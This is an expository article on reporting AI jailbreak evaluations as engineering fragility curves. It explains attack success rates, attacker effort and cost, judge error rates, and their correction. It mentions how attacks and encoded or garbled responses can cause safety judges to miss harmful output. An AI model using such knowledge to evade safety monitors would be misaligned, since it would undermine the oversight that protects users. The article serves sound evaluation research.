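# Reporting AI safety failures as fragility curves

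## What a fragility curve is and how engineers use it

A fragility curve gives the probability that a system fails in a defined way at each intensity of load. Structural engineers draw these curves for buildings, bridges, levees and nuclear plant equipment, usually with the strength of earthquake shaking on the horizontal axis. AI safety evaluators more often publish a single number. When they test whether attacks can make a language model comply with harmful requests, that number is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which the evaluator judges the attack successful.

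A single rate can hide a large difference between models. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) describes two models that an attacker asks for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. If the evaluator allows ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100 percent. Ehghaghi and colleagues want evaluators to report the attacker's effort, an idea they borrow from older computer security practice, in which analysts rate a system by its work factor, the amount of computation an adversary needs to breach it.

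With real AI systems, too, recording only whether a system was broken hides how much effort it took. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* measures the effort in money. Among four models, the cost of a successful attack varied more than a hundredfold. An attack on Grok 4.5 cost $58, while the testers found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models and estimated that one would probably cost more than $14,000.

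### One building under earthquakes

Suppose an engineer wants to know how likely a six-story office building is to collapse in earthquakes of different strengths. She needs a single number for the strength of the shaking, called the intensity measure. One common choice is peak ground acceleration, the largest acceleration the ground reaches, expressed in multiples of g, the acceleration of gravity. Another is spectral acceleration, which measures how strongly a simple oscillator with a chosen natural period and damping would respond to the same shaking.

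She also has to specify the limit state, the exact condition that counts as failure. Engineers often define it by the drift ratio, the sideways displacement of one floor relative to the next, divided by the height between them. The building then counts as failed when its largest drift ratio passes a set threshold, even if it is still standing. Schultz, Gouldby and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the Factor of Safety*, a review for the US Army Corps of Engineers, stress that failure is a relative term, meaning that the structure no longer provides a designated level of service. OpenQuake's *Fragility Models*, part of the documentation for a set of earthquake risk tools, defines four damage states for a building, from slight (minor cracking) to complete (at or near collapse), each with its own drift threshold. The same building therefore has four fragility curves, and a reader needs to know the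 limit state for each curve to interpret it.

The fragility curve gives the probability that the building reaches the chosen limit state if the shaking has intensity x. It doesn't show how often such shaking occurs. A separate hazard curve describes the environment by giving the annual rate at which shaking at a site exceeds each intensity. Engineers combine the two curves to estimate an annual rate of failure.

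One way to build the fragility curve is incremental dynamic analysis. The engineer applies a recording of a past earthquake to a computer model of the building and scales the recording up in steps until the model collapses. The intensity at which it first collapses is the building's capacity under that recording. She then repeats the process with other recordings.

Suppose ten recordings give her capacities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.0 g. At an intensity of 0.6 g, two of the ten recordings have brought the building down, so she estimates the probability of collapse there as 20 percent. At 1.0 g five of the ten have, and the estimate is 50 percent. If she plots these fractions against intensity she gets the cumulative distribution of the capacities, and this is also the fragility curve. The building collapses at intensity x exactly when its capacity under that recording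 is x or less, so

P(failure | x) = P(capacity ≤ x).

Iooss and Le Gratiet (2017), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of functional risk curves based on Gaussian processes*, also interpret the curve as the distribution of the maximum load a structure can bear without damage. The equality holds only if a recording that brings the building down at one scale also does so at every larger scale.

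One building can have ten different capacities because the intensity measure reduces a long, irregular signal to one number, and the rest of the signal also affects the damage. Of two recordings that both peak at 0.8 g, one that shakes for half a minute at close to the building's natural period will usually do far more damage than one that is a brief jolt. Engineers call this record-to-record variability. Van Biesbroeck, Gauchy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust a posteriori estimation of probit-lognormal seismic fragility curves* that different earthquake scenarios can produce identical distributions of an intensity measure even when the frequency content of their signals differs greatly. A curve from one scenario may then be wrong for another. The more closely the intensity measure tracks the building's response, the less the capacities vary and the steeper the curve becomes.

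### The lognormal formula

Engineers usually do not leave the curve as a staircase of observed fractions. They fit a smooth function with two parameters:

P(failure | x) = Φ( ln(x/θ) / β )

Here x is the intensity and ln is the natural logarithm. The median θ (theta) is the intensity at which the probability of failure is 50 percent, in the same units as x. The dispersion β (beta) is the standard deviation of the logarithm of capacity and has no units. Φ (phi) is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is z or lower. The formula calculates how far x is above or below the median on a logarithmic scale, in multiples of β, and converts the result into a probability.

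If θ = 1 g and β = 0.4, the probability at x = 0.5 g is Φ(ln(0.5)/0.4) = Φ(−1.73), or about 0.04. At x = 1 g the logarithm is zero, so the probability is Φ(0) = 0.50. At x = 2 g it is Φ(1.73), or about 0.96. Halving or doubling the intensity from 1 g moves the probability equally far from 50 percent because the curve depends on the logarithm of intensity.

The engineer with ten recordings can estimate both parameters by hand. The logarithms of her ten capacities have a mean of 0.024, which corresponds to a median capacity of about 1.02 g, and a standard deviation of 0.43. *Efficient analytical fragility function fitting using dynamic structural analysis* (Baker, 2015) explains this calculation and the maximum likelihood methods that engineers need when their tests record only collapse or survival at preset intensities.

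The dispersion matters most far from the median. With θ still at 1 g, a building's probability of failure at 0.5 g is about 0.03 percent if β is 0.2 and about 19 percent if β is 0.8, which is several hundred times higher. Above the median, the building with the smaller β is more likely to fail. As β approaches zero, the curve approaches a step, with no failures below a critical load and certain failure above it. Schultz and colleagues associate the step with brittle, well-understood systems and the gradual S-shape with systems whose capacity is uncertain.

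Differences between recordings are only one part of β. OpenQuake adds a term of 0.30 for differences between nominally similar buildings and another of 0.30 to 0.40 for uncertainty about the damage threshold. The total β is the square root of the sum of the squared terms. If the recordings alone give 0.4 and each of the other terms is 0.3, β comes to 0.58, and the probability of failure at half the median rises from 4 percent to 12. Both figures are valid, the 4 percent for one building with an exactly known threshold and the 12 percent for a class of similar buildings with an imprecisely known one.

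### Origins in nuclear safety and sources of data

Fragility curves entered engineering through studies of nuclear plants. Kennedy, Cornell and colleagues (1980), in *Probabilistic Seismic Safety Study of an Existing Nuclear Power Plant*, examined how an earthquake could melt the core at the Oyster Creek plant. They estimated the annual probability of each level of ground acceleration, then the probability that structures, piping, controls and other equipment would fail at each level. They combined these estimates using event trees and fault trees, which are diagrams that trace how the failures of parts combine to cause an accident.

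Kennedy and colleagues treated the capacity of each part as a lognormal variable and split its dispersion into two portions. One came from randomness that no further study could remove, such as differences between earthquakes with the same peak acceleration. The other came from incomplete knowledge, for instance of the exact material properties or of the errors in an approximate calculation. They argued against merging the portions into one probability of failure because a reader could then no longer tell how uncertain that probability was.

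The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then funded a larger program. In *Development of Probabilistic Seismic Failure Relationships of Nuclear Components for the SSMRP*, Bohn, Dong and colleagues needed failure probabilities for about 2,300 reactor components, which they sorted into 37 categories to reduce the work. Test data were scarce. Manufacturers mostly ran qualification tests, which show that a component keeps working at a prescribed level of shaking. Such a test puts a lower limit on capacity but gives little information about the load at which the component would fail. Better data came from an 11-year Army program to harden missile sites. That program had tested roughly 300 off-the-shelf items on shaker tables, typically beyond 15 g, and monitored whether they kept working. All of the curves for electrical components are based on its data.

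For other components, the researchers extrapolated from design calculations and surveyed experts. They wrote to more than 250 specialists and received 147 detailed replies. Each respondent estimated the loads at which a component would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of failure. The researchers gave estimates based on test data four times as much weight as those based on opinion alone.

The resulting curves differ widely. Ceramic insulators have a median of 0.17 g and a dispersion of 0.39, while diesel generators have a median of 0.65 g and a dispersion of 0.33. At a local peak acceleration of 0.3 g, the formula gives a 93 percent chance that an insulator breaks and a 1 percent chance that a generator fails.

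Later reviews sort fragility curves by much the same sources. Analytical curves come from simulation and are the most common type in the literature Schultz and colleagues reviewed. Empirical curves come from controlled experiments or surveys of damage after real events, judgmental curves come from expert opinion, and hybrid curves combine these sources. Judgmental curves can be very rough. Under 1991 guidance for levees, engineers picked one water level with about a 15 percent chance of failure and another with about an 85 percent chance, then drew a straight line between them. Damage surveys have the advantage of covering real structures in real earthquakes, but severe earthquakes are rare and nobody controls which buildings they hit.

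Engineers came to use the lognormal shape by custom partly because it simplifies the arithmetic. Bohn and colleagues calculated the capacity of many components as a design acceleration multiplied by one factor for reserve strength and another for the energy a component absorbs while it deforms. A product of lognormal factors is also lognormal, so the result keeps the same two-parameter form. The shape also rules out negative capacities, and engineers can fit it to very few tests. Baker reports that several studies found it reasonable for collapse, but says his fitting methods also work with other shapes.

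Mai, Konakli and Sudret (2017), in *Seismic fragility curves for structures using non-parametric representations*, question the validity of the lognormal assumption, which they say is nearly unanimous in the literature. They simulated a three-story steel frame under many artificial ground motions and compared lognormal curves with curves that assume no shape in advance. The accuracy of the lognormal curves depended on the intensity measure, the failure criterion and, most of all, the method used to estimate the parameters. Van Biesbroeck and colleagues would restrict the lognormal assumption to small data sets, because with more tests the error from the assumed shape soon outweighs the error from limited data.

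Performance-based earthquake engineering later put the curve to wider use. This approach starts with the intensity of shaking, estimates the building's response and damage, and then estimates consequences that an owner or a city can act on, such as repair costs, casualties and downtime. Older practice relied on the factor of safety, which is the ratio of a structure's capacity to the load at one design condition, or on a reliability index, which also describes a single design point. Schultz and colleagues prefer the fragility curve because it covers the full range of loads and gives probabilities that a risk analyst can use directly. An attack success rate (ASR) at one fixed number of attempts has the same limitation as the older measures, because it describes only one point on the load axis.

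The formula also has uses outside structural engineering. Iooss and Le Gratiet show that inspectors of steam generator tubes use a curve of the same form for the probability of detecting a flaw of a given size. The formula requires an outcome with two possible values and a scale along which the probability of each value changes.

### The vocabulary of AI safety tests

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines a jailbreak as an adversarial prompt designed to elicit behavior that the model would otherwise refuse. The evaluator starts with a harmful request, called the base prompt, and the attack either alters it or changes the system's settings. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) calls the original request the seed prompt and the altered version the attack prompt. It uses "safety evaluation" only for tests with unmodified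 seed prompts, and "jailbreak evaluation" for tests of whether the model's behavior gets worse under attack. On a fragility curve, results from the unmodified prompts would give the point at zero attack strength. The benchmark also uses "hazard" to mean a category of harm, such as violent crime or self-harm, which is unrelated to the engineers' hazard curve.

A judge decides whether each response counts as a failure. It can be a person, a simple rule such as a keyword search, or another model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the criterion it stands in for, such as a company's written policy as an expert would apply it. The criterion corresponds to the limit state, while the judge is closer to the instrument that measures drift, and often an inaccurate one. The paper also notes that most jailbreak studies equate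 safety with refusal, a practice that other researchers increasingly question.

The ASR is the share of harmful requests on which the judge finds that the attack succeeded. When an attacker may try repeatedly, evaluators often report ASR@N, the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. For the defamatory article, the two models have the same ASR@10, but ASR@1 is 100 percent for the first and zero for the second. If ASR@N is plotted against N, the second model's curve steps from zero to 100 percent at ten attempts. With several hundred requests, some would succeed on the second attempt and some on the fortieth, and the steps would merge into a gradual rise.

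A model can fail even when nobody is attacking it. One cause is distribution shift, which means that the inputs or circumstances in use differ from those in training or testing. For example, a conversation might be in a different language or much longer. The horizontal axis of a fragility curve can show the size of the shift, if there is a sensible way to measure it.

AI researchers have already begun plotting related curves. Ehghaghi and colleagues' risk-compute curve plots the share of attacks that succeed against the computation used. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* introduces a measure that maps an attacker's budget to the highest probability of a harmful continuation from any prompt found so far. This measure tracks only the worst prompt, whereas a fragility curve gives the share of all ground motions of a given intensity that cause failure.

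Unlike structural engineers, evaluators can make the actual system fail thousands of times with modest resources, so they depend less on an assumed shape for the curve. The analogy is weaker for repeated tests, because a simulated building responds the same way each time to the same earthquake recording, while a language model usually samples its responses at random and may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next. The model's capacity for a given base prompt is therefore a random quantity.

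More attacker effort does not always make an attack more successful. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues on one version of the open model Tulu 3, an attack that searches using the model's gradients needed an average of 521 trillion operations per request to succeed on half of the requests. An attack using ready-made templates needed 41 trillion. After ten steps, the template attack had also succeeded on more requests, 67 percent compared with 52 percent.

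| Engineering notion | AI counterpart | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Model together with its system prompt, filters and settings | Good |
| Limit state | Written criterion for a harmful or otherwise unacceptable response | Good, if the criterion is exact |
| Measurement of drift | Verdict of the judge | Doubtful: judges make errors that can differ between models |
| Ground motion | One attack on one base prompt, or one changed condition | Doubtful: attackers look for weak points and earthquakes do not |
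| Intensity measure | Number of attempts, computation, attacker spending or size of a shift | Doubtful: no common scale exists, and a costlier attack can be weaker |
| Capacity | Lowest attack strength at which the model fails on a given base prompt | Doubtful: random sampling can change the result from run to run |
| Record-to-record variability | Different outcomes across prompts and attacks of equal strength | Good |
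| Fragility curve | Probability of failure as a function of attack strength or shift | Good for a stated set of prompts and attacks |
| Hazard curve | How often users or attackers exceed each strength | Doubtful: attackers change their methods in response to defenses |

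## Deciding what counts as a failure

The meaning of a fragility curve depends on its limit state, the criterion for counting a response as a failure. Two evaluators who disagree about which responses are failures will draw different curves from the same test results. Evaluators also need test prompts that actually ask for something harmful, and a judge whose mistakes they have measured. An error in the limit state, the prompts or the judging can shift the curve, flatten it or give it a slope that doesn't reflect the model's behavior.

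### Damage states and graded responses

OpenQuake defines four damage states by how far a building is displaced. Slight damage begins at the displacement where the structure yields, or starts to deform permanently, and complete damage begins at the largest displacement it can sustain. The thresholds for moderate and extensive damage lie one third and two thirds of the way between these two. A building with extensive damage has already passed the slight and moderate thresholds, so the curve for a milder state should never lie below the curve for a worse one.

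Some AI evaluators grade responses in a similar way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of the language models that evaluators use as judges, had people score each response as outright refusal (1), indirect refusal (2), partial compliance (3), compliance with reservations (4), or full compliance (5). The audit counts scores of 3 and above as harmful.

Suppose an evaluator collects 100 responses at each of four attack strengths and grades them on this scale. The numbers here are invented.

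| Attack strength | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Failures, grade 3 and up | Failures, grade 4 and up | Failures, grade 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 62 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 22% | 10% | 4% |
| 4 | 40 | 18 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 42% | 22% | 10% |
| 8 | 22 | 14 | 24 | 18 | 22 | 64% | 40% | 22% |

The last three columns are fragility curves for the same model. The median is at a strength of about 5 if partial compliance counts as a failure, but beyond the strongest attack tested if only full compliance does.

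Published studies use different thresholds. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) sorts responses into failed, partially successful and successful attacks, and counts the partial successes as successes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers on its attacks, and names inconsistent definitions as one reason. Some papers count an attack as successful if the model doesn't explicitly refuse. Others require a substantive attempt at an answer, or an answer that achieves the harmful goal.

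The MLCommons benchmark gives most responses two grades, each from 0 to 2. Legitimization measures whether the response treats the harmful behavior as acceptable, and enablement measures whether it would help someone carry the behavior out. In nine of the eleven hazard categories, a response is a violation if either grade is 2. In the other two, privacy and sexual content, only the enablement grade counts. MLCommons keeps the grading rubric and the violation rule in separate documents so that it can revise one without the other.

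Unlike the damage states, these grades don't follow a single order of severity. A response can condemn a crime while explaining how to commit it, or praise the crime without offering any help, so the curves for endorsement and practical assistance could cross. Fine grades are also harder for people to agree on. When nine reviewers labeled the same 40 responses, their agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement.

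### What a measured rate estimates

Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds on 65 percent of requests and an older one on 40 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this result to a clinical trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 percent on the standard one. Doctors use the observed rates to estimate survival in a wider population that includes future patients. The population quantity is called the estimand. An attack success rate (ASR) is also an estimate, but evaluators often don't say what it estimates.

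Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand through three components:

- The success criterion, s, states which responses count as undesirable for a given base prompt.
- The goal distribution, D, is the population of harmful requests that the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about.
- The conditions, C, cover the attacker's method, resources and information, along with any other constraints on the test.

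For a single attempt per request, the estimand is the probability that a request drawn from D produces a response that meets the criterion:

α = P( s(response, prompt) = 1 ), with the prompt drawn from D.

In the actual test, a judge stands in for s and a finite list of base prompts stands in for D.

The paper considers two rates comparable if they meet two requirements, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the estimands would make sense even if the evaluator knew them exactly. The paper finds jailbreak studies that fail this requirement by comparing the best of hundreds of attempts with a single attempt, which is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Measurement validity means that the test measures its estimand. An exact criterion can still be useless, as in the paper's example of a rule that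 a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

On a fragility curve, attack strength x is one of the conditions, so every point has its own estimand, α(x). The curve is coherent if the criterion, the goal distribution and all other conditions stay the same along it. If the evaluator used harder requests at higher strengths, the slope would reflect both the effect of the attack and the difficulty of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues object to comparisons between types of harm for a related reason. Nobody calibrates the difficulty of the prompts, so a model may face the equivalent of a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate speech.

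### Prompts that break no policy

The base prompts can fail to represent D in a more basic way. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreak methods. Each prompt was supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Even without any attack, the measured success rate ranged from 31 to 52 percent depending on the model, and it reached 80 to 94 percent in some categories.

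The researchers then checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one prompt would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Many ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write scripts for calling constituents, without giving the details it would need. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80 percent for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and concluded that the models were vulnerable despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. That conclusion doesn't follow if the policy doesn't clearly prohibit what most of the prompts ask for.

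Harmless prompts distort a fragility curve most at its lower end. Suppose a fraction h of the prompts are harmless, the model answers them at every attack strength, and the judge counts each answer as a failure. If F(x) is the true curve for the harmful prompts, the evaluator will measure

h + (1 − h)·F(x).

If two in ten prompts are harmless and answering them counts as a failure, the curve starts at 20 percent before any attack begins. The lognormal formula requires a probability of zero there, so fitting it would give a lower median and a larger dispersion, making the model look weaker and less predictable than it is.

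*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports ambiguous requests in widely used collections too, including questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. It recommends restricting test sets to content that most or all developers consider harmful, so that a test doesn't penalize a model for something its developer chose to allow. However, this narrows the goal distribution by leaving out disputed harms.

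MLCommons screened its prompts by testing about 12,000 candidates on 12 models. It kept those to which at least two models gave an unsafe response, favoring prompts that most of the others handled safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 per hazard category, looking for a clear harmful goal and wording that attacks could easily transform. This process should remove many harmless prompts, but MLCommons acknowledges that the remaining 264 are not a random sample of harmful requests. The height of a curve based on them therefore applies only to this selection.

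### How judge errors change a rate

Even with a sound criterion and sound prompts, the judge makes mistakes. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of true failures that the judge catches, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. A fraction α of all responses are true failures, and the judge flags TPR·α of the total from among them. The remaining 1 − α are safe, and from these it flags FPR·(1 − α). On average, therefore,

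measured rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can receive different scores. Both systems actually fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each system's responses correctly. The judge catches 76 percent of system A's failures and flags 16 percent of its safe responses, which gives A a score of 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. It catches 90 percent of system B's failures and flags 30 percent of its safe responses, which gives B a score of 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. A reader would conclude that A is much safer. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not expose the problem, because it is the same for both systems.

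Real judges differ by at least this much. The paper cites tests in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64 and 36 percent, reversing the order of the two models. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than 5 million responses and found that success rates differed by up to 25 percent for particular attacks and up to 24 percent for particular models.

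In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) gave the same 12 million responses from a small open model to two judges. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4 percent of them, a classifier from the HarmBench project flagged 0.3 percent, and both flagged only 0.12 percent. The choice of judge changed the position of the fitted curve. According to the fitted model, an attempt on the median prompt succeeds about once in 22 tries by Granite's verdicts and once in 685 by HarmBench's. The choice also changed the curve's steepness, because the spread between prompts, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.55 with Granite and 1.16 with HarmBench.

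### Floors, ceilings and false slopes

If the judge's error rates are the same at every attack strength, the formula applies to each point of the curve:

measured(x) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·F(x).

With a false positive rate of 2 percent and a true positive rate of 90 percent, the expected measured curve stays between 2 and 90 percent, however strong or weak the model is. The middle of the curve hardly moves. For example, if the true curve has a median of 1 and a dispersion of 0.4, the measured rate reaches 50 percent at a strength of about 1.05 rather than 1.

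The lower tail changes far more. At a strength of 0.25, the true probability of failure is about 0.03 percent, but the rate measured with the judge is 2 percent. An evaluator who draws a lognormal curve through the measured point and the measured median gets a dispersion of about 0.7 instead of the true 0.4. This error matters most for a widely used model facing weak attacks, because its expected number of failures depends on the lower tail.

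If a judge misses enough harmful responses, even an attack that always works can fall below the threshold for success. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, require a score of 75 percent before they call a jailbreak universal. When they checked their judge against 600 human labels, it flagged 2.3 percent of safe responses and missed 23.6 percent of harmful ones, so an attack that worked on every request would score about 76 percent on average. In biology the judge missed 33 percent, so the same attack would typically score 67 percent and fall short. These scores are averages and the judge's error rates vary between models, so some attacks can still pass, and experts did find ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3. But the leaderboard probably undercounts them.

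The MLCommons figures show that a judge's error rates on one set of responses may not carry over to another. In calibration, the MLCommons judge flagged 37.9 percent of safe responses as violations and missed 16.4 percent of actual violations. If those error rates applied to the benchmark, its average measured violation rate would be at least 37.9 percent, but the benchmark reports 11.08 percent without attacks and 18.65 percent with them. The calibration set contained 859 responses from 12 models to other prompts, and it may have included fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

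The floor can also differ from prompt to prompt. Biroli hand-labeled 500 responses from a further run of 4 million. On the 20 hardest prompts, only 2 of 97 responses that Granite alone flagged were harmful. The measured rate on those prompts was little more than the judge's false positive rate of about 1.4 percent. Across all prompts, 14 percent of Granite's flags were correct, compared with 79 percent of HarmBench's.

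HarmBench was precise, but it caught only 30 percent of the harmful responses that at least one judge had flagged, while Granite caught 85 percent. Biroli also checked a sample of 96 responses that both judges had passed and found that 3 were harmful. If that share held for all 3.8 million such responses, the judges would have missed about 119,000 harmful ones, roughly four times as many as they caught. The share is estimated from only three harmful cases, so its 95 percent interval is wide, from 1 to 9 percent. Even at 1 percent, the judges would have missed more harmful responses than they caught.

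If the judge's error rates change with attack strength, the measured failure rate can change even when the true rate doesn't. Suppose a model fails 5 percent of the time at every attack strength, and the judge always catches 90 percent of those failures. If stronger attacks make the responses more garbled, and this raises the judge's false positive rate from 1 to 15 percent, the measured failure rate rises from 5 to 19 percent.

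There is evidence for this mechanism. Chouldechova and colleagues note that attacks which append nonsense text to a prompt may produce incoherent answers, and that common judges wrongly count some of these as successes. In one study, the judge had flagged responses that contained only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that judge accuracy varies with the attack, the model and the combination of the two. Its headline result, that judges do barely better than chance, needs some care because people labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which are harder to judge than a typical batch with many plain refusals. Still, people labeled only 1,437 of those 6,642 flagged responses as harmful.

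False alarms set a minimum measured failure rate, which rises with the number of attempts per request even if the judge stays the same. If the judge has a false positive rate of 2 percent and its errors are independent, a request that the model always handles safely has a 2 percent chance of at least one false alarm after one attempt and an 18 percent chance after ten.

Judge errors can also hide a curve's slope. If an attack leads the model to answer in code, a judge that can't decode the answer may mark it as safe. MLCommons left one of its twelve attacks out of the results because of a limitation in its judge. Three of the five larger models it tested produced fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. MLCommons suggests that the judge may have been unable to read the responses, or that the models may have recognized the attack or failed to understand the altered prompts.

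### Correcting the curve

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true failure rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. With a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 2 percent, a measured rate of 10 percent becomes 9.1 percent. The correction can give an impossible result when the error rates come from responses unlike those being scored. For example, the MLCommons calibration figures would turn its measured failure rate of 18.65 percent into minus 42 percent.

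*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flags that are correct. On one small model, this moved the attack with the highest reported success rate to last place. The correction removes the false flags that can keep the measured rate above zero, but it doesn't add back the failures the judge missed, so the corrected rate can still level off below 100%.

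Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to language-model judges and work out its uncertainty. If p is the measured rate among n responses, and people have labeled m₀ safe and m₁ harmful responses to estimate the judge's errors, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)².

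More test responses shrink only the first term, because the others depend on human labels. Labels on safe responses matter most at the low end of a curve, where α is small, and labels on harmful responses matter most near the top. Lee and colleagues propose labeling a small pilot sample first and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labeling between the two groups. For a judge with a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 30 percent, and a measured rate of 30 percent, they need about 200 labels, split evenly, to get a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

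The cause of the judge's mistakes determines whether an evaluator can reuse those labels at other attack strengths. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction stays valid on a new mix of responses if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the response is truly positive or negative. Garbled and encoded answers violate that condition. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that using one set of error rates for two models whose rates differ produces a bias proportional to 1/(TPR − FPR). Even a small difference in error rates can therefore cause a large bias when the judge is weak.

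Fiedler's real-data test used exam answers, which the judge marked as correct or incorrect. In biology, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on those from Gemma 3. Correcting two such models' scores with the same error rates can rank them in the wrong order with apparent confidence, as happened in one of Fiedler's comparisons. The same risk arises when an evaluator measures the judge's error rates on unaltered prompts and applies them to the strongest attack, because the two produce different kinds of response.

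The safest course is to collect human labels at every intensity level and report the judge's error rates for each model and level. Collecting 200 labels per level for each of four models, at six levels, takes 4,800 labels, fewer than *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected for its audit. Beyer and colleagues ask only for a manual check of about 100 responses for each new attack or defense. That is enough to notice a judge that has stopped working, but too few to correct precisely for the judge's errors.

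Very low failure rates remain hard to measure. If a judge flags 4 of 200 safe responses, its false positive rate is 2 percent, give or take about 2 points, so a measured failure rate of 2.5 percent is compatible with no failures. In this range it is often easier to read every flagged response, as Beyer and colleagues recommend where possible. If the judge flags 2 percent of 1,000 responses, there are only 20 to read. The evaluator also has to check a random sample of the responses the judge passed, because the flagged responses don't include the failures it missed.

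## Choosing the scale of attack strength

After deciding what counts as a failure, an evaluator still needs a measure of attack strength for the horizontal axis. Structural engineers have many measures of earthquake intensity and judge them mainly by two properties, efficiency and sufficiency, which Luco and Cornell (2007) defined in *Structure-specific scalar intensity measures for near-source and ordinary earthquake ground motions*.

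An intensity measure is efficient if it predicts the building's response with little scatter. With a perfectly efficient measure, every earthquake recording scaled to the same intensity would bend the building equally far, so one simulation at each intensity would be enough. Real measures leave some scatter, which adds to the dispersion (β). Halving the scatter cuts the number of simulations needed for a given precision to about a quarter, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations.

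An intensity measure is sufficient if, once the engineer knows its value, nothing else about the earthquake helps her predict the response. If x is the intensity, m the magnitude of the earthquake and r its distance from the site, sufficiency means that

P(failure | x, m, r) = P(failure | x).

Luco and Cornell compared several measures by simulating three buildings under ordinary earthquakes and under earthquakes close to the fault, and applying linear regression. In a typical regression, the engineer fits the logarithm of the drift as a straight line in the logarithm of the intensity. The less the points scatter around the line, the more efficient the measure is. If the points from large or nearby earthquakes lie mostly on one side of the line, the measure isn't sufficient. One of the measures was relatively efficient and sufficient for all three buildings and both kinds of earthquake.

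### Equal intensity, different frequencies

Sufficiency often fails because a building responds most strongly to shaking near its own natural frequency, and peak ground acceleration doesn't measure how fast the ground moves back and forth. In the 1985 Mexico earthquake, the most damaged buildings were those that sway about once every two seconds, whatever their age.

Suppose a tall building has a median capacity of 0.5 g under slow shaking and 1.5 g under fast shaking, with a dispersion of 0.3 in both cases. At a peak acceleration of 0.5 g, it collapses half the time under slow shaking and about once in 8,000 times under fast shaking. An engineer who tests with equal numbers of slow and fast recordings will report a failure probability of 25 percent at 0.5 g. If nine in ten of her recordings are slow, she will report 45 percent for the same building.

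Engineers assume sufficiency to save work, since they can then use a single curve for every seismic scenario. Van Biesbroeck and colleagues say that current intensity measures don't satisfy this assumption, especially for structures that respond non-linearly or vibrate in several modes. They still estimate fragility curves, but with signals generated to match one stated scenario.

Spectral acceleration at the building's natural period removes part of the problem, since it measures the shaking at the frequency that matters most. But the scale then depends on the building, so fragility curves for buildings with different periods have different horizontal axes, and an engineer can't compare their medians directly.

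For an AI system, a measure of attack strength is efficient if the model fails at nearly the same strength from one test to the next, with few failures far below the median failure strength and few survivals far above it. It is sufficient if, at a given strength, the probability of failure does not depend on the method of attack, the topic of the request or the attacker's skill.

### Ratio scales and ordered levels

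The lognormal formula also requires a ratio scale, which has equal units and a true zero, because it depends on ln(x/θ) and so the ratio of two intensities must be meaningful. Ground acceleration, attempts, arithmetic operations, dollars and hours all qualify. If an evaluator switches from hours to minutes, a median of 2 hours becomes 120 minutes and the dispersion, β, stays the same. Other conversions change the dispersion too. For example, squaring every intensity doubles β. A dispersion measured over attempts is therefore comparable with one measured over dollars only if every attempt costs about the same.

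Some scales only put levels in order. The Mercalli scale grades earthquakes from I to XII by their effects, such as whether people wake up or chimneys fall. Level VIII is worse than level IV, but it isn't twice as strong in any physical sense.

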